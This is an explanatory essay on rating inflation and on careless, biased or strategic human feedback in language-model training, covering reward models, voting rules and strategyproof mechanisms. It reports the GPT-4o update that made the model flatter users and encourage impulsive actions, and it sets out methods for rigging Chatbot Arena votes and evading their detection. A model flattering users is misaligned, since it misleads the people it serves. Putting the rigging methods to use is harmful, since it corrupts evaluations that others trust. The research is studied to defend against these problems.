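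Experience may have a different effect where reviewers and the people they rate belong to the same community. *Inflation in Reputation Systems* describes newcomers who rate fairly candidly at first, then inflate their ratings as they learn to return favours. As veterans, they become more candid again because they want to help the whole community.

Ratings can also rise because different people start to give them. In October 2019 Steam, a shop for computer games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares reviews written just before and just after three hours of play, in a collection of 21.6 million. Once the prompt was introduced, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above three hours as just below, and the jump in the positive share at three hours was 6.6 percentage points larger than before the prompt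 was introduced. Ratings could rise without any player being insincere, because the prompt reached people who had liked a game enough to keep playing.

Sellers can also push ratings up by starting with low prices. *Harvesting Ratings* models firms that charge little at first, earn good ratings because buyers get good value for money, and then benefit from the reputation.

### Redesigned rating scales

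A platform can replace numbers with words that are harder to use insincerely. A client who gives five stars for acceptable work may hesitate to call it the best they have ever had. Garg and Johari tested a scale made up mostly of positive adjectives in a randomised trial in an online labour market. The scale reduced inflation and revealed more about workers' quality than numbers did, according to Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*.

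Ratings on the worded scale did not rise during the trial, but Filippas and colleagues doubt that changing a scale can solve the problem permanently. The clients who wrote "terrible" but gave 2.4 stars show that written feedback can stay harsh even as star ratings become more lenient. However, the platform did not turn that feedback into a score that employers could use to compare workers. If it had, clients might have softened their wording too.

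Shan, Sun and Wang (2026) propose in *Two is better than one* that platforms ask different users different yes-or-no questions. Half might say whether a job was above average, and half whether it was the best they had ever had. The easier question separates poor work from decent work, and the harder one separates decent from excellent. The paper proves that splitting one question into two like this never makes the ranking worse and nearly always improves it.

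With four ratings per item, the ideal questions would ask whether the item was better than 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, these questions would score 0.8. Choosing each question based on earlier answers would raise the score to about 0.94. But the proof assumes that everyone applies the stated standard exactly and honestly, and a client who feels sorry for a worker could answer yes to any of these questions.

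From February 2021, the music app Piki made listeners wait longer to give higher ratings: 3 seconds to dislike a song, 6 to like it and 12 to "super-like" it. Shahout and colleagues found that users became pickier and more alike in how they rated. Before the change, a rating was about four times as strongly associated with the listener's usual generosity as with other people's ratings of the song. Afterwards, it was about two and a half times as strongly associated. In a later randomised trial, a longer wait for the like button led to fewer likes but more super-likes, since people who had already waited 9 seconds were willing to wait 3 more.

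### Adjusting for generous and strict raters

Rater-specific adjustment compares each rating with what the same person usually gives. If one client averages 4.8 stars and another averages 3.5, four stars is a low rating from the first and a high one from the second. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes research on film ratings in which the most active users liked the same films as everyone else but scored nearly all of them lower. Rater-specific adjustment would remove that difference. It cannot help with a client who gives everyone five stars, because that client's ratings never vary.

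Uber makes only half of this adjustment. It says it removes ratings from riders who consistently give low ones, but describes no similar rule for riders who always give five stars (Uber, 2023). Removing the low ratings protects drivers from unfair riders, but it also pushes averages up and could discard the opinion of a strict rider who reserves five stars for exceptional drivers.

On some platforms, a drop of a tenth of a point or less in a worker's rating can move them into a lower pay bracket, Rice Business reports. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Sora Jun and colleagues found that white workers on a home-services platform were 3.5 percentage points more likely than non-white workers to get a perfect rating, and that non-white workers earned 91 cents for each dollar white workers earned. Replacing five stars with thumbs up or down removed the racial gap in ratings for new workers, according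 to Rice Business. The simpler scale leaves less room for subtle bias, but customers can't use it to distinguish good work from excellent work.

A platform can also lower inflated scores itself, but it may lose sales. One Asian food-delivery company had spread out its restaurants' ratings and reduced the average, then in 2017 restored the inflated ratings in one neighbourhood of 48 restaurants. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, by Aziz, Li and Telang, reports that customers then ordered more but tried fewer new restaurants, and sales became more concentrated among the popular ones. A company that considers only short-term orders therefore has a reason to leave ratings inflated.

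### What a model can learn from inflated ratings

The five-star limit prevents a model from correcting for inflated ratings. If every client could add half a star to every rating, the model could subtract it and rank workers as before, but under the limit a four raised to a five looks the same as a five the job deserved. When 85% of contracts have a perfect score, the scores alone cannot show which of those jobs were excellent and which were merely acceptable.

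To estimate how much this matters, Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by which worker was being rated. The unexplained share rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. If workers' abilities remained equally spread out, as the estimate assumes, most of the variation in later ratings was noise.

A model trained to predict ratings, including the reward model in RLHF, also learns the raters' habits. A model trained on reviews from 2015 would learn that "terrible" work deserves 2.4 stars, and one trained on several years of undated reviews could wrongly treat a four from 2007 as the same judgement as a four from 2016. More stars may not even mean better quality. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) shows in theory that large rewards for top ratings can attract so many weaker sellers to the five-star category that a perfect score becomes less credible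 than a slightly lower one.

Dissatisfied buyers often leave no rating, but sales records can be used to recover some of that missing information. Nosko and Tadelis suggested dividing an eBay seller's positive ratings by all sales instead of by the number of ratings. Two sellers with 98 positive ratings out of 100 look identical, but if one made 120 sales and the other 200, their scores become 82% and 49%.

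Ratings may also still reflect changes over time, although these become harder to see. If complaints double relative to praise, a game with 70% positive reviews falls to 54%, while one with 95% falls only to about 90%. On Steam, Chen and colleagues identified downturns from reviews players wrote in their first two hours of play. A label with fixed percentage boundaries, based on reviews written just after three hours, responded to 42% of these downturns before the prompt and 12% afterwards. Yet they found no clear loss in how well the reviews written just after three hours distinguished real change from noise, because there were so many more of them. A model designed for smaller movements near the top could therefore detect more of these downturns than the label. It would also raise more false alarms, since none of the alternative rules they tested on Steam's public score beat the label at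 the same false-alarm rate.

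## Self-interested and careless feedback in language model training

People who rate a chatbot's answers can affect the answers everyone else gets, because developers use the ratings to train the chatbot. A client who inflates a freelancer's rating has a narrower effect, mostly on that freelancer's next job.

Raters can give misleading feedback in language model training without trying to game the training. Some users sincerely like flattery, so their thumbs-up is an honest report. A paid annotator who clicks at random to finish sooner is gaming the payment system and probably doesn't care what happens to the model. Only a rater who misreports their preferences to steer the model is gaming the training itself.

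### From a label to a model's behaviour

Companies pay annotators to compare answers, and they also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. These sites use the votes to rank models, and researchers have also trained reward models on data from them, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024).

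To fit a reward model's scores, s, to people's choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance is 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

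Suppose 100 annotators compare an accurate answer, A, with a flattering one, B, and 60 of them prefer A. The difference between the answers' fitted reward scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Standard RLHF would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by e^(s/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model originally gave A and B equally often.

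| Labels | Votes for A and B | Fitted difference | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10 at random | 59 and 41 | 0.36 | 97% |
| 10 always for B | 54 and 46 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 20 always for B | 48 and 52 | −0.08 | 31% |

Training can turn a modest preference into near-certain behaviour. Ten random labels have little effect here because they favour neither answer, but ten labels biased against A remove more than half of its lead, and twenty reverse it.

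Random labels do more damage when the right choice is obvious. If 99 of 100 annotators would reject a dangerous answer, the fitted difference in reward between the two answers is 4.6. If ten of the 100 labels are random, the vote becomes about 94 to 6 and the difference falls to 2.8.

A reward model is a neural network trained on many comparisons to learn which features people prefer. One mistaken label may therefore have little effect, but the same bias across thousands of questions can make the model generally favor certain features, such as praise.

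### Careless annotators and voters

Zhao and colleagues tested how much random voting could change a ranking. They took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed where it was.

Random votes don't favour any model, but they can still reorder models whose scores are close. The three models appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, which made their positions easier to disturb. The experiment doesn't show how many real voters are careless. Zhao and colleagues assumed 10% and knew of no study from which to estimate the true share.

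Careless labels are hard to identify afterwards because careful people also disagree. In one study, four computer science undergraduates judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They had unlimited time and rated specific qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that dismissed annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues would therefore dismiss some careful ones.

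Paid work gives people a clearer reason to be careless. Futurism describes internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained from Scale AI, which supplies training data. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors on a project to train Google's AI systems submitted work labeled "spam" in the documents, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Many still got paid. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

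The documents show that some contractors submitted worthless work for money, but not how much of it reached Google's models. They also describe written work, so they give no error rate for preference labels.

Checking annotators' qualifications helps only if the person who passed the check does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Buyers get access to paid jobs, and the company no longer knows who is doing them, as with the Amazon drivers who let others use their verified identities.

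### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

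Changing how much each feedback signal counts in training can make a model favor flattering answers even if every click is honest. Suppose the main signal scores an accurate answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the click signal has the rest, the accurate answer leads by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones.

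OpenAI's pre-launch checks relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because the trial users had responded well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

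OpenAI could see its own training data, so its account is good evidence that user clicks can contribute to flattery by a model. But the company changed several things at once and did not say how much of the problem each one caused.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people generally prefer a chatbot to agree with them. They used three collections of human preferences: choices by crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), votes by visitors (Chatbot Arena), and choices by annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). An AI grader scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, for explicit validation.

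| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Agreement is often appropriate because many users' claims are true, so cases in which the user is wrong are more revealing. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the answer that agreed more was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. The preference for agreement depends on who judges, what they judge and what instructions they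 get.

A weak preference could still matter. When two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In the earlier example, training turned a similar preference of 60% into a behaviour that appeared 98% of the time. The effect in a real model would depend on what else its reward signals favoured.

The study also did not include ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account. A user rating a reply about their own life may judge differently from an annotator comparing two replies to a stranger.

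Some flattery does not come from training labels. Across 14 finished models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory of users worsen sycophancy in some cases.

### Votes that move a leaderboard

A developer gains publicity when its model ranks highly on Chatbot Arena, so it has a reason to vote for its own model. The site tries to prevent this by revealing the models' names only after the vote.

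Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a model can often be identified from its answers. They put the same questions to 22 models and trained a simple classifier to recognise a chosen model from the words it used. With well-chosen questions, the classifier was more than 95% accurate for most models.

They then simulated an attacker on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for one model whenever the classifier identified it, and abstained otherwise. It took 322 votes to raise the fifth-placed model to fourth, and 3,127 to raise it to first. Raising the bottom model four places took only 381 votes, because low-ranked models usually have fewer votes.

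The attacker also had to keep asking questions until the chosen model appeared, which took about 18,000 questions for the 322 votes and about 206,000 for the 3,127 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by also voting on questions where the chosen model did not appear. If the chosen model is just behind a rival, a vote for a third model over that rival lowers the rival's score and may let the chosen model overtake it. Because the Bradley-Terry calculation fits all the scores together, even a vote between two other models can slightly change the gap between the chosen model and its rival.

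Min and colleagues, who also used about 1.7 million past votes, report that hundreds of manipulated votes can improve a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes and an attacker who knew the models' names, their method raised models by about ten places on average, while voting only on the chosen model raised it by four. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the names. Models rose five places on average when the attacker had the full voting history and three when the attacker knew only the public scores.

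The vote counts in the two studies are not directly comparable. Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker requests, so their "hundreds" should be compared with the other study's 18,000 questions, not its 322 votes.

Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes in a dataset of about 100,000 could raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a similar gain there could take up to 100,000 manipulated votes if the same proportion holds.

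A voter can also help a model with honest votes. In another simulation, Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 comparisons in whichever language suited a model best. Extra questions in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. A search for dishonest votes would not detect this, because every vote reflects a real preference. The researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight.

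### Defences at Chatbot Arena

Huang and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. According to the published version of their study, it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated programs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also lists removing duplicate questions among the site's safeguards.

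These measures make manipulation more expensive. Without them, the attacker's main expense would be building the classifier, which Huang and colleagues estimate at $440. Vote limits force the attacker to use many accounts, and requiring a login makes each account harder to get. If the site ignores repeated questions, the attacker must train a new classifier for each new question, which costs about $2.20.

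Bot protection alone did not prevent automated voting. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 questions to the live site and vote on the answers. They chose "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. About 20% of the answers came from a family of models whose developer released it two days later, which suggests that the site was showing new models more often to collect votes on them. A developer who knew this could find its own model much faster just before a launch.

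Checking for unusual voting patterns helps until attackers adapt. Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted randomly whenever the model they were targeting was absent, but not one who voted according to the public ranking. They suggest publishing slightly altered scores to expose attackers who copy them, though this also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. In a test by Min and colleagues, when about 20% of an attacker's votes were made to look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker's gain shrank by less than 15%.

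The changes in rank in these studies were all simulated. In a note in the 2025 study, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard.

### Different people in one reward model

Honest, careful feedback can also mislead a model if it reflects circumstances that the model has no information about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint helps the model answer that user, but training on it could lead the model to give vegan recipes to people who did not ask for them. An AI filter classified only 48% of the critical comments in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

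Discarding all such comments would waste good information. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into answers, a small model corrected 78% of them when given a simulated user's comment and 43% without one.

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so training on them can also favor a majority's mild preference over a minority's serious need. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If developers train the chatbot on users' preferences, it will mention the grant less often. That slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

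Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling such comparisons acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With three candidates, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

The result follows from how Bradley-Terry scores are calculated. The calculation raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It stops when each answer's predicted average win rate matches the real one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their average win rate, as a Borda count does. The proof assumes unlimited data in which people compare every pair equally often.

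Suppose 50 people rank three answers to a question about a leaking tap. Thirty prefer a short list of steps, then a full explanation, then advice to call a plumber. The other twenty prefer the full explanation, then the advice to call a plumber, then the short list. The table shows the points each answer gets if everyone ranks honestly, and if 20 of the 30 people who prefer the short list falsely rank the advice to call a plumber above the full explanation.

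| Answer | Everyone honest | 20 people misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | 60 | 60 |
| Full explanation | 70 | 50 |
| Call a plumber | 20 | 40 |

The full explanation wins if everyone is honest, even though 30 of the 50 people prefer the short list. The short list's supporters make it win by misreporting a choice that does not involve it. Min and colleagues used the same weakness when they voted against a model's rivals.

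Developers who train a language model on people's preferences may choose a voting rule without realising it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that preference training can act as a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

A different scoring rule can weaken the incentive without removing it. Fleisig and colleagues tested one that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. They wanted to stop developers from raising a model's rank by entering copies of other models that it beats more easily than its rivals do. The largest gain from ten copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Economists have also designed rules that make honest feedback the best strategy under stated assumptions.

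Developers can also look for disagreement in the feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They trained it on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. The new model did so for 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, and it was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

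### Whether ordinary raters misreport

Voters exploit the Borda count when they care about the result. Fleisig and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Reilly that documents strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

Paid annotators have much less to gain from steering a chatbot. They usually see a few answers at a time, do not know how others are voting, contribute one label among thousands, and may never use the finished model. Misreporting a preference would probably change nothing they care about, whereas clicking quickly saves time on every task. They are therefore more likely to be careless than to misreport strategically, although organised groups or people with a stake in a particular answer could behave differently.

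There is better evidence that people adjust their feedback when they expect it to affect them. Cen and Ilyas found this in an experiment with "likes" and "dislikes", described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). Half of the participants expected personal music recommendations, and half were told only that researchers wanted to learn about people's tastes. In the accompanying survey, many people admitted to "gaming" their own recommendation algorithms, though a sizeable share said they did not want to manipulate them. People who are shaping their own recommendations have a much stronger motive to adjust their feedback than an annotator has.

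People may also use feedback to teach rather than to report a fixed judgement. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog and rated each of its moves. They tended to rate the same move positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively if it had behaved well, so their ratings depended on whether it was improving. Nothing suggests that they sought an advantage for themselves.

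Neither experiment tested people who label answers for a language model. A direct test could use the music experiment's design and tell half the annotators that their labels would shape an assistant they would later use. Without such a test, nobody can say how many annotators misreport their preferences to steer a model.

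## Feedback rules that make honest reporting worthwhile

How a developer combines annotators' feedback determines whether any of them can gain by misreporting their preferences. If none can, the developer does not need to know how many misreport.

Suppose five people say how long a chatbot's answers should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and their true ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the mean, the length is 5. The person who wants 8 can report 10 instead, which raises the mean to 5.4. If the developer uses the median, the exaggeration has no effect, because the middle report is still 5. That person could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the answers shorter.

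A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when the outcomes lie on one line and everyone has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less as they move away from it in either direction. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin and notes that groups cannot gain by misreporting together either. For example, if the median is below 6, two people who want 6 and 8 cannot raise it together, because both are already above it.

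The median loses this property if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the person who wants 2 likes either a one-line answer or a thorough one, and would rather have 6 than 5. They raise the median from 5 to 6 by reporting 10.

If the developer uses the mean, almost everyone has a reason to misreport. If all five keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by changing theirs, they report 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10. The mean happens to be 5 again, but the developer can no longer tell what anyone wants.

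### How one labeler can mislead the training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether RLHF can be designed so that labelers gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. In the paper's setup, each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers. Each answer has a score on features such as accuracy and brevity, and its value to a labeler is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight the labeler gives that feature. Labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they usually pick the answer they value more. A strategic labeler chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the AI model whose answers have the highest average value to labelers, a measure economists call social welfare.

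Suppose Ana values only accuracy and Ben values only brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. Together, they get 1 from A and 0.75 from B, so the model should give A. But if Ana labels as though she dislikes brevity as much as she likes accuracy, A seems to be worth nothing to her. The apparent totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model gives B. Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets 0 instead of 0.5.

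A single labeler can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers value accuracy at 1 per point and an eleventh values only humour. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B scores 0.01 on humour and 1 on formality, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler pretends to value formality at 10 per point, B seems to be worth 10, slightly more than A's 9.9. The model switches to B, so the eleventh labeler gains 0.01 while the others lose 9.9 between them.

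The labeler can make a preference for formality look very strong by choosing the more formal answer every time, because under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with weak preferences choose inconsistently.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic labeler can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The example is a worst case because the honest labelers have weak preferences and none of them objects to formality.

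### The limit on strategyproof methods

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that let voters rank the candidates in any order, pick a single winner without using chance, and can produce at least three different winners. The only such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem to RLHF by turning elections into labeling problems. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each voter a labeler whose values match the voter's ranking. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to follow one labeler and ignore the rest.

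Suppose there are ten labelers. The dictator values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictatorship picks A, which has a total value of 1, although B has a total value of 9.99.

Picking the dictator at random would help here, because B would win nine times out of ten. But suppose instead each labeler has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. A random dictator always picks their own favourite, worth about 1 in total, even though the shared second choice is worth 9.9 in total.

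With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. This limit also applies to randomized methods. The loss can be much smaller where labelers mostly agree.

A developer can still choose a rule that is harder to manipulate than the Borda count. An and Du suggest Condorcet rules, which choose any answer that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. In the earlier example of the leaking tap, the short list beats both alternatives by 30 votes to 20, so its supporters would have no reason to misreport. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that people can still manipulate such a rule in some other cases.

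### The pessimistic median

The theorem does not apply to the median of answer lengths because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings. For example, someone whose ideal length is 2 cannot prefer 8 to 4. Kleine Buening and colleagues need a similar restriction, so they assume that a developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, anywhere within its range. A labeler who likes humour then wants as much of it as possible, because more humour never means less accuracy. But real features often conflict, as when a more thorough answer is also longer.

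The method estimates each labeler's weights from that person's own labels, along with a range of weights that would fit the labels reasonably well. It then takes the median weight across labelers for each feature. Since the true weights could lie anywhere in their ranges, it scores each possible model using the least favourable medians those ranges allow, and picks the model with the highest score. This pessimism stops it from choosing a model that looks good only because there is little data about it.

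Suppose three labelers put weights of 3, −1 and −1 on humour. The median is −1, so the model avoids humour. The labeler who likes humour couldn't change this by claiming a weight of 100, because the median ignores how strongly people feel. But the average weight is positive, so a humorous model would have produced more total welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks as the number of labelers grows, because the median weight approaches the average. This holds if weights are spread evenly around their average but can fail if they are lopsided. If 70% of labelers have a weight of −1 and 30% have a weight of 3, the average is 0.2 and the median stays near −1 no matter how many people take part. The rule would then neglect a minority with a strong need, such as students who rely on the Pell Grant.

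The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights. A labeler who slightly likes humour might, by chance, produce labels that suggest a dislike of it. Exaggerating makes that error less likely, so the labeler can benefit from it. The most that a labeler can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels each labeler provides, so quadrupling n would halve it. The labels must also cover every kind of behaviour the model could adopt, because a false report might push the model towards any of them.

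If we leave out constants and smaller factors, the welfare loss is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More labelers reduce the √(d/k) term but increase the k√(d/n) term. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to provide 100 times as many labels to keep that second term from growing. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real loss may be smaller, but the formula suits a few dedicated annotators better than millions of users who each click occasionally.

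The guarantee also covers only labelers who act alone. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 3 on humour and −1 on formality, Ben puts −1 on humour and 3 on formality, and Cal puts −1 on both. If all three are honest, the model avoids both features. If Ana and Ben each pretend to like the other's favourite, the model adopts both features, and Ana and Ben are better off.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. In the related paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They prove that voting separately on each choice is strategyproof. Nobody gains by exaggerating because only the direction of a vote counts.

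They prove the same for random dictatorship, which would give answer A 60% of the time if 60% of people preferred it. Pooled RLHF can work like this if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and have equal influence on every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real preferences about subjects such as kidney allocation to compare the welfare effects of different rules, but did not test whether people would misreport.

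### Three kinds of misleading report

Other approaches use payments, track people's accuracy or filter out unreliable users. The table compares what each approach can deter or correct. A biased report here is a sincere one influenced by something irrelevant, such as an answer's length.

| Approach | Careless reports | Biased reports | Strategic reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | No | No, if most labelers share the bias | Yes, approximately, from people acting alone | Proofs |
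| Charges for influence | Not studied | No | Yes, from people acting alone | Proofs and computer experiments |
| Peer prediction | Yes | No, if raters share the bias | Only if lost pay outweighs the gain | Theory and tests on language models |
| Weights based on accuracy | Yes | Yes, if the truth emerges later | Only from people who want a high weight | Proofs, simulations and radio data |
| Reliability estimates | Yes, by filtering | No | No | Proofs and simulated users |

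### Charging people for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports how much it values each possible answer, and the company maximises the total value minus a penalty for changing the model too much. The paper proves that without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. For example, a group that sees some value in every answer can gain by understating the value of the one it likes least.

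The solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each group for the loss its report causes to the others. Suppose three hospitals have to share either model A or model B. North values A at 6, East values B at 4, and West values B at 3. B wins 7 to 6. If North claims that A is worth 8, A wins, but the others lose 7, so North has to pay 7 for a model worth only 6 to it.

If all three are honest, East pays 3 and West pays 2. But East and West can avoid paying if each claims that B is worth 100. B would then win even if either one of them were left out, so neither appears to have made anyone else worse off.

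Sun and colleagues also prove that small errors in measuring preferences create only a small incentive to lie. In experiments with trained language models, misreporting was profitable without the payments, and the payments made honesty the better choice. The scheme assumes that groups can put a money value on the model's answers and will pay to influence them. That may suit business customers, but annotators expect the company to pay them.

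### Paying for informative reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It pays annotators according to how well their reports predict what another annotator says, so no one needs to know the right answer.

Suppose 60% of annotators call an answer accurate. If one annotator honestly calls it accurate, the chance that another agrees is 80%. If one honestly calls it inaccurate, the chance that another calls it accurate is 30%. One possible reward is the natural logarithm of the other person's chance of giving their report, given yours, divided by their chance of giving it in general. Someone who says "accurate" then earns ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, if the other person agrees, and ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, if not. These are the average rewards when the other annotator is honest:

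| The annotator | Says "accurate" | Says "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the answer is accurate | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Thinks the answer is inaccurate | −0.40 | 0.18 |
| Has not read the answer | −0.10 | −0.19 |

Annotators who have read the answer earn the most by reporting honestly, while those who haven't read it lose money on average. But if every annotator always said "accurate", each would earn 0.29 per answer, more than the 0.13 they would average by being honest. The company can remove that profit by recalculating the percentages from current reports, since a report that never varies predicts nothing. Annotators who all favour longer answers could still earn good rewards, whether they agreed to do so or share the bias.

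Under Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If annotators typically expect 20% to prefer a concise answer and 30% do, choosing it earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. Choosing the detailed answer earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13.

A minority opinion can earn more than the majority's. In theory, people do best by answering honestly because those who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. Someone who holds an opinion therefore expects others to underestimate how many people will report it. The argument depends on having many participants who share the same general beliefs about the population.

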